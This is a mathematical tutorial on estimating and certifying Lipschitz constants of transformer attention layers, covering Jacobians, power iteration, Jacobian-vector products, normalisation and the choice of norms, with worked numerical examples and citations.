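# Estimating the Lipschitz constant of transformer attention layers with power iteration and Jacobian-vector products, and what the estimates can certify

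## What a Lipschitz constant measures and what an attention layer computes

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a neural network, it measures sensitivity, since a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal only if the constant is large. Attention layers are the main building block of transformers, the type of network behind current large language models and many image models.

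Interest in the subject comes largely from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network get them wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on sensitivity, that testing a network against known attacks gives no information about other attacks. A proven limit covers every alteration up to a given size. Such limits are hard to get. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that computing the constant is NP-hard even for a plain feed-forward network, although the constant of each layer is known. For an attention layer, even the single-layer constant is not known, so researchers work with estimates and bounds.

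### The constant, the Jacobian and the spectral norm

For a function $f$ of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ such that $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$ for every pair of inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives tanh as an example. Its slope is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else, so $L=1$. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant because it gets steeper without limit as $x$ increases, and $\sqrt{|x|}$ has none because it does the same as $x$ approaches zero. A function with no constant over all inputs can still have one over a restricted set. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the exponential has the constant $e^2$, or about 7.39.

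For a function $f$ with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian matrix $J$ takes the place of the slope. At an input $x$, it holds the partial derivatives of $f$, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. A short step $v$ from $x$ changes the output by roughly $Jv$. The ratio of the length of $Jv$ to the length of $v$ depends on the direction of $v$. The largest value of this ratio is the spectral norm $\lVert J\rVert_2$, which equals the largest singular value of $J$.

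A small example is enough to show most of what can go wrong later. Let $f(x)=W\tanh(x)$ act on pairs of numbers, with tanh applying to each coordinate separately and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin tanh has slope 1, so $J=W$. The matrix $W$ maps $(1,0)$ to $(3,4)$, which is 5 times as long, and $(1,1)$ to $(3,9)$, which is 6.71 times as long. The factor 6.71 is the largest for any direction, so it is the spectral norm of $W$. It equals the square root of 45, the larger eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. The larger eigenvalue of $W$ itself is only 5, so a procedure for finding spectral norms has to work with the product of the matrix and its transpose.

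### One input, a set of inputs, all inputs

At the point $(1,1)$ the slope of tanh has dropped to 0.42. The Jacobian there is $0.42\,W$, with spectral norm 2.82. The same function is thus much less sensitive at one input than at another, and a statement about its Lipschitz constant means little until it names the inputs. Castin and colleagues define the local Lipschitz constant at an input $X$ as the spectral norm of the Jacobian at that input, and the constant on a set $\mathcal X$ as

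$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_{|\mathcal X})=\sup_{X\neq Y\in\mathcal X}\frac{\lVert f(X)-f(Y)\rVert}{\lVert X-Y\rVert},$$

where "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. If $\mathcal X$ is the whole input space, the constant is global. Dot-product attention, the standard kind, has no global constant, as Kim and colleagues proved, so the choice of set matters more here than for most layers.

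On a convex open region, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the local constants. This holds because the output never changes faster than that supremum allows as the input moves along the segment from $X$ to $Y$. Castin and colleagues state the result for connected regions, but connectedness is not enough. A counterexample is the angle travelled around a ring with a narrow cut through it. The slope of this function is modest everywhere, yet two points on either side of the cut can be very close while their angles differ by nearly a full turn. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the equality for convex domains. The sets that matter most for attention, in which every token vector has at most a given length, are convex.

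The word "local" has a second use in the literature. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) contrasts local constants with the global constant over the whole space, then writes its results as spectral norms of the Jacobian and leaves the supremum over inputs implicit. A "local" constant can therefore describe one input or a whole set of inputs. The single-input sense matches what automatic differentiation computes.

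### The attention layer

The input to an attention layer is a sequence $X=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of $n$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers that stands for a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. In the notation of Castin and colleagues, one attention head has three weight matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. The head turns every token into a query $Qx_i$ and a key $Kx_j$. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is the inner product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head width $k$. Collecting the weights into a single query-key matrix $A=K^\top Q/\sqrt k$ gives

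$$\text{score}_{ij}=x_i^\top A^\top x_j .$$

The softmax function then exponentiates the scores of each token $i$ and divides them by their sum:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^n\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_l)} .$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The $n$-by-$n$ table of these weights is the attention matrix $P$. All its entries are positive and every row sums to 1. The output for token $i$ is the weighted average of all tokens, passed through the value matrix:

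$$f(X)_i=V\sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Each token enters this formula both inside $P$ and outside it, and the derivative shows the effect. If every token $x_j$ moves by a small $\epsilon_j$, the output for token $i$ changes by

$$V\sum_j P_{ij}\,\epsilon_j+V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\left(x_i^\top A^\top\epsilon_j+x_j^\top A\,\epsilon_i\right),\qquad m_i=\sum_l P_{il}x_l .$$

The first sum is what we would get if the weights in $P$ stayed fixed. The second comes from the change in the weights, and it grows with the size of $A$, the norms of the token vectors and how far the tokens spread around their weighted average $m_i$.

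A full layer runs $H$ heads in parallel, usually with $k=d/H$, multiplies the output of head $h$ by another matrix $W^{(h)}$ and sums the results. BERT and GPT-2, the two language models in the experiments of Castin and colleagues, have 12 heads per layer and $d=768$, so each head has width 64. Models that generate text apply a causal mask, which lets token $i$ attend only to tokens 1 to $i$. The mask makes the entries of $P$ above the diagonal zero, and the softmax runs over the remaining entries.

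Two more parts surround the heads. The residual connection adds the input back, so that the block computes $X+f(X)$. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales each token separately:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)}+\beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A simpler variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean and the $\beta$, and divides by the token's root-mean-square size. The original transformer normalised after the residual connection, $\mathrm{norm}(X+f(X))$. Most newer models normalise before attention, $X+f(\mathrm{norm}(X))$. Either way the tokens that reach the heads have limited length. Before the learned scaling a normalised token has length at most $\sqrt d$, so afterwards it cannot be longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest entry of $\gamma$ in absolute value, plus the length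 of $\beta$. Any such limit is a token radius $R$. In a freshly initialised GPT-2 every entry of $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is zero, which gives $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$, and Castin and colleagues report the same figure for the tokens they fed through such a model.

### Products with the Jacobian and what they cost

Writing out the Jacobian $J$ of an attention layer is rarely practical. For 100 tokens with $d=768$, it has 76,800 rows and as many columns, or 5.9 billion entries. Automatic differentiation can compute products with $J$ without forming the matrix.

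A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) is $Jv$ for a chosen direction $v$ in the input space. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes how to compute it with forward mode, which splits the layer into elementary steps $f_1,\dots,f_K$, such as matrix multiplications and exponentials. Starting from $s_0=X$ and $t_0=v$, the program computes at each step the value $s_k=f_k(s_{k-1})$ and the direction $t_k=J_k t_{k-1}$, where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of $f_k$. The final direction $t_K$ equals $Jv$ up to rounding error.

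A vector-Jacobian product (VJP) is $J^\top u$ for a direction $u$ in the output space. Reverse mode, the general form of backpropagation, runs the layer forwards and stores the intermediate values it will need. It then starts from $r_K=u$ and computes $r_{k-1}=J_k^\top r_k$ backwards through the steps until it reaches $r_0=J^\top u$. Taking the VJP of the map $u \mapsto J^\top u$ gives a JVP, so software that offers only reverse mode can still compute both.

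According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, a Jacobian-vector product (JVP) or vector-Jacobian product (VJP) takes about three times the arithmetic of evaluating the function, including the evaluation itself. Each further JVP at the same input takes only about as much arithmetic as one evaluation. Forward mode, which computes JVPs, can discard intermediate values as it goes, while reverse mode, which computes VJPs, needs memory that grows with the depth of the computation. In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) give typical running times of 1 to 3 times that of evaluating the function for forward mode and 5 to 10 times for reverse mode, but warn that both vary a great deal between programs.

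The time and memory needed to compute a JVP through attention depend heavily on the implementation. *Channel Match* (2026), a paper on faster generation of 3D shapes, reports timings for 15,000 tokens on a single A800 graphics processor. A straightforward PyTorch version took 114.4 milliseconds for the forward pass and 454.4 with the JVP, about four times as long, and memory use rose from 27.8 to 67.6 gigabytes. A purpose-built JVP routine needed 41.7 milliseconds and about 0.2 gigabytes. That is still nearly nine times as long as the forward pass alone takes with FlashAttention, an optimised routine that never stores the full matrix $P$ and finishes in 4.8 milliseconds.

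### Chains and sums of layers

If a layer $g$ follows a layer $f$, the constant of the chain is at most the product of the two:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g\circ f)\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f).$$

A change of length $r$ at the input has length at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,r$ after the first layer, $f$, and at most $\mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,r$ after the second, $g$. If the constants hold only on particular sets, the set for $g$ must contain every output of $f$ on its own set. The Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. The identity map has constant 1, so a block with a residual connection, $x + f(x)$, has a constant of at most $1+\mathrm{Lip}(f)$.

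The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged and have constant 1. Multiplying the constants treats the layers' worst directions as if they lined up. Brau and colleagues call the product overly pessimistic for ordinary trained networks, though it is still a valid upper bound as long as each factor is a valid upper bound for its layer.

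Attention does not split into a chain of this kind. Its softmax step has a small constant, 1/2 according to Luo and colleagues, who correct the value of 1 in some earlier work. But the scores that enter the softmax are products of tokens with tokens, so their rate of change grows with the length of the token vectors, and the head then multiplies the softmax output $P$ by the tokens again. A bound for attention therefore needs its own derivation and a token radius $R$.

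### Four quantities in order

For an input $X$ and a region that contains $X$ with some room around it, four numbers always stand in the same order:

$$\text{computed estimate at }X\;\le\;\text{local constant at }X\;\le\;\text{constant on the region}\;\le\;\text{certified bound}.$$

For any nonzero direction $v$, the ratio $\|Jv\|/\|v\|$ is at most the spectral norm of $J$. Power iteration looks for a direction with a larger ratio by repeatedly multiplying $v$ by $J^\top J$ and rescaling it. Apart from rounding error, the resulting estimate approaches the local constant from below. By contrast, a certified bound is a value proved to be at least the true constant on the region.

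The function $W\tanh(x)$ from earlier illustrates all four quantities. At $(1,1)$, the direction $(1,0)$ gives an estimate of 2.10, and one round of power iteration raises it to 2.80. The local constant there is 2.82. On the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 2, the constant is 6.71 because the square includes the origin. A simple certified bound is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$, which is never below the spectral norm and here equals 7.07.

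| Procedure | What it approximates | Where the result falls |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration on a weight matrix | Spectral norm of the matrix | At or below |
| Power iteration with JVPs and VJPs at one input | Local constant at that input | At or below |
| Search for the input with the largest local estimate | Constant on the region searched | At or below |
| Product of power-iteration estimates along a chain of linear layers | Constant of the chain | Either side |
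| Proved formula with safe values for every norm in it | Constant on the stated region | At or above |

The fourth row is the easiest to misread. The composition rule inflates the product while errors in power iteration reduce it, so the result usually looks large enough to be an upper bound but isn't guaranteed to be one. Kim and colleagues note that power iteration underestimates the constant of a single linear map, so it doesn't give an upper bound there either. They add that a search over inputs also gives only a lower bound, since even a thorough search may stop at a local maximum.

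A guarantee must hold for every input in the region, and only the last of the four quantities, the certified bound, does. In the example, the distance from $(1,1)$ to the origin is 1.41. If the local constant of 2.82 held throughout, the output would change by at most 3.98, but it changes by 7.23. The certified bound allows a change of up to 10, which is loose but correct. Robustness certificates divide the gap between the top two class scores by a Lipschitz bound. If that bound is too small, some inputs within the distance certified as safe may change the prediction.

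## Choosing the map, the set of inputs and the norm

A certified bound of 50 for "attention in GPT-2" would mean very little on its own. It could apply to one head or a full layer, to token vectors of norm 1 or 30, and to changes in every token or in only one. Any of these choices can change the bound by a factor of ten, so two very different constants for the same model may both be correct.

### Which map

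Castin and colleagues prove their bounds for single heads. In their experiments, they run BERT and GPT-2 on text, record the tokens that arrive at an attention layer, and estimate the local Lipschitz constant of all 12 heads together at those tokens. These estimates leave out the residual connection and the normalisation.

Getting from heads to a layer takes one inequality. If head $h$ has constant $L_h$ on some set, the layer's constant on that set is at most

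$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert W^{(h)}\rVert_2\,L_h .$$

Kim and colleagues also use a version that stacks the head outputs before multiplying, which gives $\sqrt{\sum_h L_h^2}\;\lVert W^O\rVert_2$, where $W^O$ holds the output matrices side by side. With 12 heads, and every $L_h$ and $\lVert W^{(h)}\rVert_2$ equal to 1, the sum over heads is 12, while the stacked version is between 3.5 and 12, depending on how much the output matrices overlap. When the heads are unequal, either bound can be smaller, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the lower value.

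The residual connection can raise or lower the Lipschitz constant. With a single token, the attention weight is always 1, and the layer reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix $M$. The layer has constant 0.9 whether $M=0.9I$ or $M=-0.9I$, but the block $x+Mx$ has constant 1.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The rule $1+\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ gives 1.9 in both cases, so an estimate for the block should come from running the procedure on the block itself.

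A robustness certificate must cover the whole network, because an attacker changes the pixels of an image and cannot directly change the tokens in a later layer. For text, the map usually starts at the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. The vocabulary is finite, so a Lipschitz constant over all vectors also covers changes that no edit of the text could produce. This makes the bound larger than necessary, but it is still valid.

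### Why the tokens need a limit

Kim and colleagues' proof that dot-product attention has no global constant is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the score of token $j$ for token $i$ be $a\,x_ix_j$ with $a\neq 0$, and let the value weight be 1. The output for token $i$ is the weighted average $m_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$, and its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_i}=P_{ii}+a\,P_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-m_i)+a\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)^2 .$$

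The last sum is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. Now set $x_i=0$. All of token $i$'s scores become zero, so it attends equally to all $n$ tokens whatever their values, and the middle term vanishes. What remains is

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac1n+a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

and nothing limits the variance of the other tokens.

With $a=1$ and the three tokens $0$, $t$ and $-t$, the derivative is $\tfrac13+\tfrac23t^2$, which is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. Small finite steps also have a large effect. At $t=100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5, because the change shifts the token's attention from an even split towards one of two values that lie very far apart.

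For longer token vectors, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and the result holds for every $p$-norm from 1 to infinity. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not generally make the layer Lipschitz, since some other token then has a query of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues extend the result to several heads, arguing that the layer combines them linearly. This extension needs a condition on the output weights, such as an invertible $W^O$, because two identical heads with opposite output matrices would cancel. They also optimised the inputs of a trained attention layer to increase the norm of its Jacobian, and the norm kept growing.

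One response is to change the layer. Kim and colleagues do this with L2 attention, which has a global constant. For standard attention, the tokens must be restricted to a bounded region. Any such region gives a finite constant, but Kim and colleagues warn that the constant can still be too large to be useful. It grows at least as fast as the square of the token radius $R$. Castin and colleagues give an example in which one token is at zero and the rest are split evenly between $+R$ and $-R$ along one direction, and the local constant grows like $R^2$.

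### What normalisation does to the tokens

Normalisation already provides this limit. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) work out its geometry in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which projects the token onto the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. It then rescales the result to length $\sqrt d$, which puts every token on a sphere inside that hyperplane. The learned gain $\gamma$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the learned shift $\beta$ moves its centre. RMSNorm skips the projection and gives an ellipsoid with semi-axes $\sqrt d\,|\gamma_i|$. The surface stays a sphere only if all entries of $\gamma$ have the same absolute value, as they do at the start of training.

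The token $(1,2,6)$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so the normalised token is $(-0.93,-0.46,1.39)$, with length $\sqrt3$. A gain of $(1,1,2)$ increases the length to 2.96. The maximum length for any token with this gain is 3, while the simple formula $\sqrt d\,\max|\gamma_i|$ gives a bound of 3.46. This gap is negligible in 768 dimensions.

Slack from the gain $\gamma$ matters more. If one entry of $\gamma$ is 10 and the rest are 1, the token radius goes up tenfold and any bound that contains $R^2$ goes up a hundredfold, even if the head gives almost no weight to that coordinate. Castin and colleagues point out that with RMSNorm the gain can move into the weights. Multiplying column $i$ of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ by $\sqrt d\,\gamma_i$ leaves the layer's output the same and gives every token length 1. The large gain then raises the bound only to the extent that the head uses that coordinate.

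An $R$ derived from the normalisation parameters holds for every text, but an average from sample texts does not. The figures that Castin and colleagues report for two pretrained BERT layers, about 15.5 and 21.5, are root-mean-square lengths over the tokens of an input, which can be much smaller than the token radius. An input with 99 tokens of length 10 and one of length 100 has a root-mean-square length of 14.1 but a token radius of 100. In pretrained GPT-2, the lengths also vary with the length of the text, so a figure from short passages may not apply to long ones.

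Normalisation limits the growth that Kim and colleagues found but does not remove the mechanism behind it. RMSNorm rules out a token at zero, but a token's query can still be zero. In a model with $d=768$ and no biases, a head of width 64 maps a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to the zero query. A normalised token in that subspace attends equally to all the others, as the zero token did, and its derivative again contains their spread, which can now reach at most about $R^2$.

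### Normalisation has its own constant

If the map includes normalisation, it also divides each token by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which scales small movements perpendicular to both the all-ones vector and the centred token by $1/\sigma$. The tokens $(1,2,6)$ and $(0.01,0.02,0.06)$ have the same normalised form, but the same small movement of this kind changes the normalised output a hundred times as much for the second.

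Implementations add a small number $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid division by zero. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proves that the spectral norm of LayerNorm's Jacobian, leaving out the gain, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} .$$

At the common setting $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, this is 0.1 for a token with variance 100, 1 for variance 1, 10 for variance 0.01 and 316 for variance zero. Without $\epsilon$ it has no upper limit. *LipsFormer*, a 2023 vision transformer in which every component has a Lipschitz constant, replaces LayerNorm for that reason. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) keeps LayerNorm, and must assume either that inputs stay away from zero or that $\epsilon$ is present.

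Published values for the global constant differ widely. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives $\epsilon^{-1/2}\max_i|\gamma_i|\,d$, which is about 243,000 for $d=768$ and a gain of 1. Than's result removes the factor $d$ and leaves 316, which is still a worst case for tokens with zero variance. If every token that can occur has variance at least $v_0$, Than's result, multiplied by the largest gain, bounds the norm of the Jacobian by $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{v_0+\epsilon}$. Proving such a $v_0$ for every input in the region is hard. Normalisation treats each token separately, so a single low-variance token loosens the bound for the whole sequence.

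If normalisation comes before attention, this factor multiplies the Lipschitz constant of attention and leaves the residual path alone. If it comes after the residual connection, the factor multiplies the constant of the whole block. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also studies a newer layout, used in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, that normalises both the input and the output of each module. The paper proves that with normalisation only at the input, training admits solutions with arbitrarily large layer outputs. Even with weight decay, its upper limit on the hidden states grows exponentially with depth. So the ellipsoid describes the inputs to the heads, while the block as a whole may receive much longer vectors. This partly helps a Lipschitz bound, since tokens with a large variance make the factor $1/\sigma$ small.

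The small $\epsilon$ also shortens each output by the factor $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, so tokens end up inside the ellipsoid. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) finds most of them close to the surface. A token with variance $10^{-5}$ keeps only 71% of its full length, but the limit $R$ holds in both cases.

### Straight paths and curved sets

Most proofs bound a Lipschitz constant by the largest Jacobian norm on the set, which is safe only if the set is convex. The reason lies in an integral along the straight line between two inputs:

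$$f(Y)-f(X)=\int_0^1 J\big(X+t(Y-X)\big)\,(Y-X)\,dt .$$

If the line leaves the set, the integral includes Jacobians that nobody has bounded.

The cut ring from the previous section shows how large the error can be. Let the ring run from radius 1 to radius 2, and remove a wedge 0.02 radians wide. The angle around the ring changes at a rate of at most 1 per unit of distance. But two points at radius 1 on either side of the cut are 0.02 apart and their angles differ by 6.26, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 313. In their appendix, Castin and colleagues replace connectedness with the right condition, which is that the set contains a path between any two of its points that is as short as the distance between them. The weaker condition in their main text doesn't affect their bounds, which they prove for tokens in a ball.

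This problem arises in practice with normalised tokens, because they lie on an ellipsoid and the straight line between two points on it passes through the inside. The simplest remedy is to work with the whole ball of radius $R$ instead of just the surface. However, the ball also contains short tokens that never occur, including the troublesome zero token.

The path between two inputs can also stay on the surface. Once the gain is folded into the weights, RMSNorm tokens lie on a sphere, and the great-circle path between two of them is at most $\pi/2$ times as long as the straight line. The same bound holds for a whole sequence if each token follows its own great circle. So if the largest local constant over all normalised inputs is 40, the Lipschitz constant on that set is at most 63. This factor of 1.57 is often worth accepting to leave out the interior.

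The bound for LayerNorm still holds on the tokens with variance at least $v_0$, although they do not form a convex set either. If we ignore $\epsilon$, normalising these tokens is the same as moving each mean-subtracted token to the nearest point of a ball and then enlarging the ball. The first step never increases the distance between two tokens.

All images within a given distance of a photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1, form a convex set, so they can serve directly as the starting region. After one layer of the network, the corresponding set of tokens is generally not convex, so a bound for the next layer needs a convex set that contains it.

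### Which norm

Castin and colleagues measure a change to a sequence by its Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change when the whole sequence is treated as one long vector. This measure allows every token to change at once.

If an attacker can replace only one word or one image patch, the relevant constant is the one for changes to a single token, which is the spectral norm of that token's columns of the Jacobian. The full constant is at least the largest of these $n$ norms and at most $\sqrt n$ times as large. For example, with 100 identical tokens and $V=I$, every output is the average of the inputs. Moving all tokens by the same vector moves every output by that vector, and the full constant is 1. Moving one token by a unit vector shifts each of the 100 outputs by 0.01, which changes the whole output by $\sqrt{100}\times 0.01=0.1$ in norm. The full constant is therefore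 $\sqrt n=10$ times the single-token constant, which is the largest ratio possible.

The output norm also matters. Suppose each of 100 tokens puts nearly all its attention on token 1, and the attention weights barely respond to small changes. Moving token 1 by one unit then moves all 100 outputs by one unit each. The Frobenius norm of the output change is 10, although no single output moves by more than 1. Restricting the input change to one token is useful only at the network's input, because the change has usually spread to other tokens after the first attention layer.

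For images, attacks often limit the maximum norm, the largest change to any single colour value. For a vector $\delta$ of $m$ numbers the two norms satisfy

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\sqrt m\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $m=150{,}528$ values, so $\sqrt m$ is 388. Many vision transformers cut such an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 768 values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, some typical changes look like this:

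| Change to the image | Maximum norm | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.0039 | 1.52 |
| Every value in one patch by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.87 |
| Every value in the image by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| Black image to white image | 1 | 388 |

A Euclidean certified radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees safety, when every value in the image can change, only against changes of up to 0.0013 per value, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Covering all changes of up to 8/255 per value this way would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. The pixel scale also needs to be stated, because if the model begins by dividing pixel values by 0.225, its constant for the original pixels is 4.4 times its constant for the rescaled ones.

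Constants convert in a similar way. For a map from $m$ numbers to $q$ numbers,

$$\mathrm{Lip}_\infty\le\sqrt m\,\mathrm{Lip}_2,\qquad \mathrm{Lip}_2\le\sqrt q\,\mathrm{Lip}_\infty ,$$

where the subscript gives the norm on both sides of the map. For a matrix, $\mathrm{Lip}_\infty$ is the largest row sum of absolute values, which needs no power iteration. The matrix $W$ of the previous section has row sums 3 and 9, so its constant is 9 in the maximum norm and 6.71 in the Euclidean norm.

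These factors are worst cases, and a direct calculation in the norm of interest often gives a smaller number, but not always. Kim and colleagues bound LayerNorm directly in the maximum norm and get $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\epsilon$ multiplied by almost $d$. Converting the Euclidean bound gives a factor of $\sqrt d$ instead, which for $d=768$ is 27.7 rather than almost 768.

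## Estimating the spectral norms of the attention weight matrices

Every bound for attention contains spectral norms of weight matrices, so an error in one of these norms carries over to the bound. The norms are the easy part of the problem because they do not depend on the input. A laptop can compute all the singular values of a 768-by-768 matrix in about a second, which is the sensible choice for a one-off measurement. Power iteration, which finds only the largest singular value, is useful for much larger matrices and for training, where the norm changes with every update. It also works when only products with the matrix are available, as with the Jacobian of an attention layer.

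### Power iteration on $W^\top W$

The procedure multiplies a random vector $v$ by $W$, then by $W^\top$, and repeats. Each repetition multiplies the component of $v$ along the $i$-th right singular vector of $W$ by $\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $W$. The component with the largest factor grows relative to the others, so $v$ turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Rescaling $v$ to length 1 after every repetition prevents overflow and underflow.

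```
v = vector of independent standard normal numbers
v = v / ‖v‖
s_old = 0
repeat at most T times:
    u = W v
    s = ‖u‖                      (the current estimate)
    if s - s_old <= tol * s: stop
    s_old = s
    z = Wᵀ u
    v = z / ‖z‖
return s
```

Power iteration stops when two successive estimates differ by less than a chosen fraction. This rule comes from *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (Martinsson and Tropp, 2020), which applies it to eigenvalues. Each step takes about $2mn$ multiplications for an $m \times n$ matrix, or about 1.2 million for a 768 by 768 matrix.

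Since $v$ has length 1, the estimate $s$ is the factor by which $W$ stretches $v$, so apart from rounding error it never exceeds the spectral norm. The largest estimate from several random starts is therefore the closest to the norm. Within each run, the estimate never decreases from one step to the next.

Take $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,\,2.9)$, whose spectral norm is 3, and start from $(1,1)$. After $k$ steps $v$ points along $(9^k,\,8.41^k)$. At $k=5$ this is $(0.814,\,0.580)$ after rescaling, and

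$$s=\sqrt{(3\times0.814)^2+(2.9\times0.580)^2}\approx2.967,$$

which is 1.1% low. Kireeva and Tropp (2024), in *Randomized matrix computations*, derive the rate of convergence for eigenvalues. For singular values it means that each step eventually multiplies the error in $s^2$ by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^4$, so that after $k$ steps the error has shrunk like $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^{4k}$. Here the factor per step is 0.87, and an estimate within 0.1% of the truth takes 26 steps. If the second singular value were 1.5, the factor would be 1/16 and three steps would bring the error down to 0.01%.

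The estimate can be accurate even when convergence is slow. The starting vector $(1,1)$ gives 2.950, which is 1.7% low, because the matrix's two singular values are nearly equal and it stretches vectors in both singular directions by nearly the same factor. O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft (1979), in *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix*, observed that the estimate is often good after very few steps, even for large matrices whose top eigenvalues are close together.

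### What a random start guarantees

Starting from $(0,1)$, power iteration on the same matrix gives 2.9 at every step, because the starting vector has no component along the top direction and multiplication cannot create one. Del Corso (1997), in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start*, gives this as the reason for choosing the starting vector at random, which makes the probability of such a failure zero.

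In high dimensions, though, a random vector has only a small component along any given direction. Suppose a 768-by-768 matrix has one singular value of 1 and 767 of 0.9, and the start has equal components along all the singular directions. The estimate then develops like this:

| Steps | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9001 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.9002 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.9011 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 9.1% |
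| 16 | 0.954 | 4.6% |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

A stopping rule with a tolerance of 0.1% would end this run after one step, with the estimate still 10% low. Kireeva and Tropp describe the flat stretch as a burn-in period, which can last about $\log(2n)/(2\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)/\sigma_1^2$. This is 19 steps for this matrix, so requiring a minimum number of steps, say 50, is a better safeguard than a tight tolerance.

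The residual can be used to check that $s$ is close to a singular value of $W$. For a unit vector $v$, some eigenvalue of $W^\top W$ lies within $\lVert W^\top Wv-s^2v\rVert$ of $s^2$. *symveig* (2026), a paper on verified eigenvalue computation, makes a bound of this type rigorous with explicit terms for rounding. For $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,2.9)$ after five steps, the residual proves that $W$ has a singular value between 2.92 and 3.01, but not that this is the largest one. At the bad start $(0,1)$, the residual is exactly zero even though $s=2.9$ and the largest singular value is 3.

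Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved in 1992 how well a random start does on average. In the form that Martinsson and Tropp give, the result for a matrix with $n$ columns is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\sigma_1^2-s_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}\right]\le 0.871\,\frac{\log n}{k-1}\qquad(k\ge2),$$

where $s_k$ is the estimate after $k$ steps and the average runs over the random starts. The bound holds for every matrix, including those with $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$. With $n=768$ it guarantees an average error in the squared norm of at most 5.8% after 100 steps, and getting this down to 1% takes about 580. When the ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ is known, a second bound is often much better. Kireeva and Tropp prove that the average error is at most $\sqrt{2n}\,(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^{2k}$, which for a ratio of 2.9 to 3 falls below 1% after 123 steps. The exponent is $2k$ instead of $4k$ because the average includes starts with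 an unusually small component along the top direction.

The Lanczos method gives a better estimate from the same products because it uses the best combination of all the vectors computed so far, while power iteration uses only the last. The corresponding guarantee of Kuczyński and Woźniakowski reaches 1% for $n=768$ after 108 steps. Tropp (2021) explains in *Analysis of Randomized Block Krylov Methods* that, in general, the number of steps needed for a relative error $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for methods of this kind and like $1/\varepsilon$ for power iteration. Running these methods from several starting vectors at once mainly reduces the risk of a bad result. After the burn-in, every further $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps divide Tropp's bound on the failure probability by about 7 with one starting vector and by about 400 with three.

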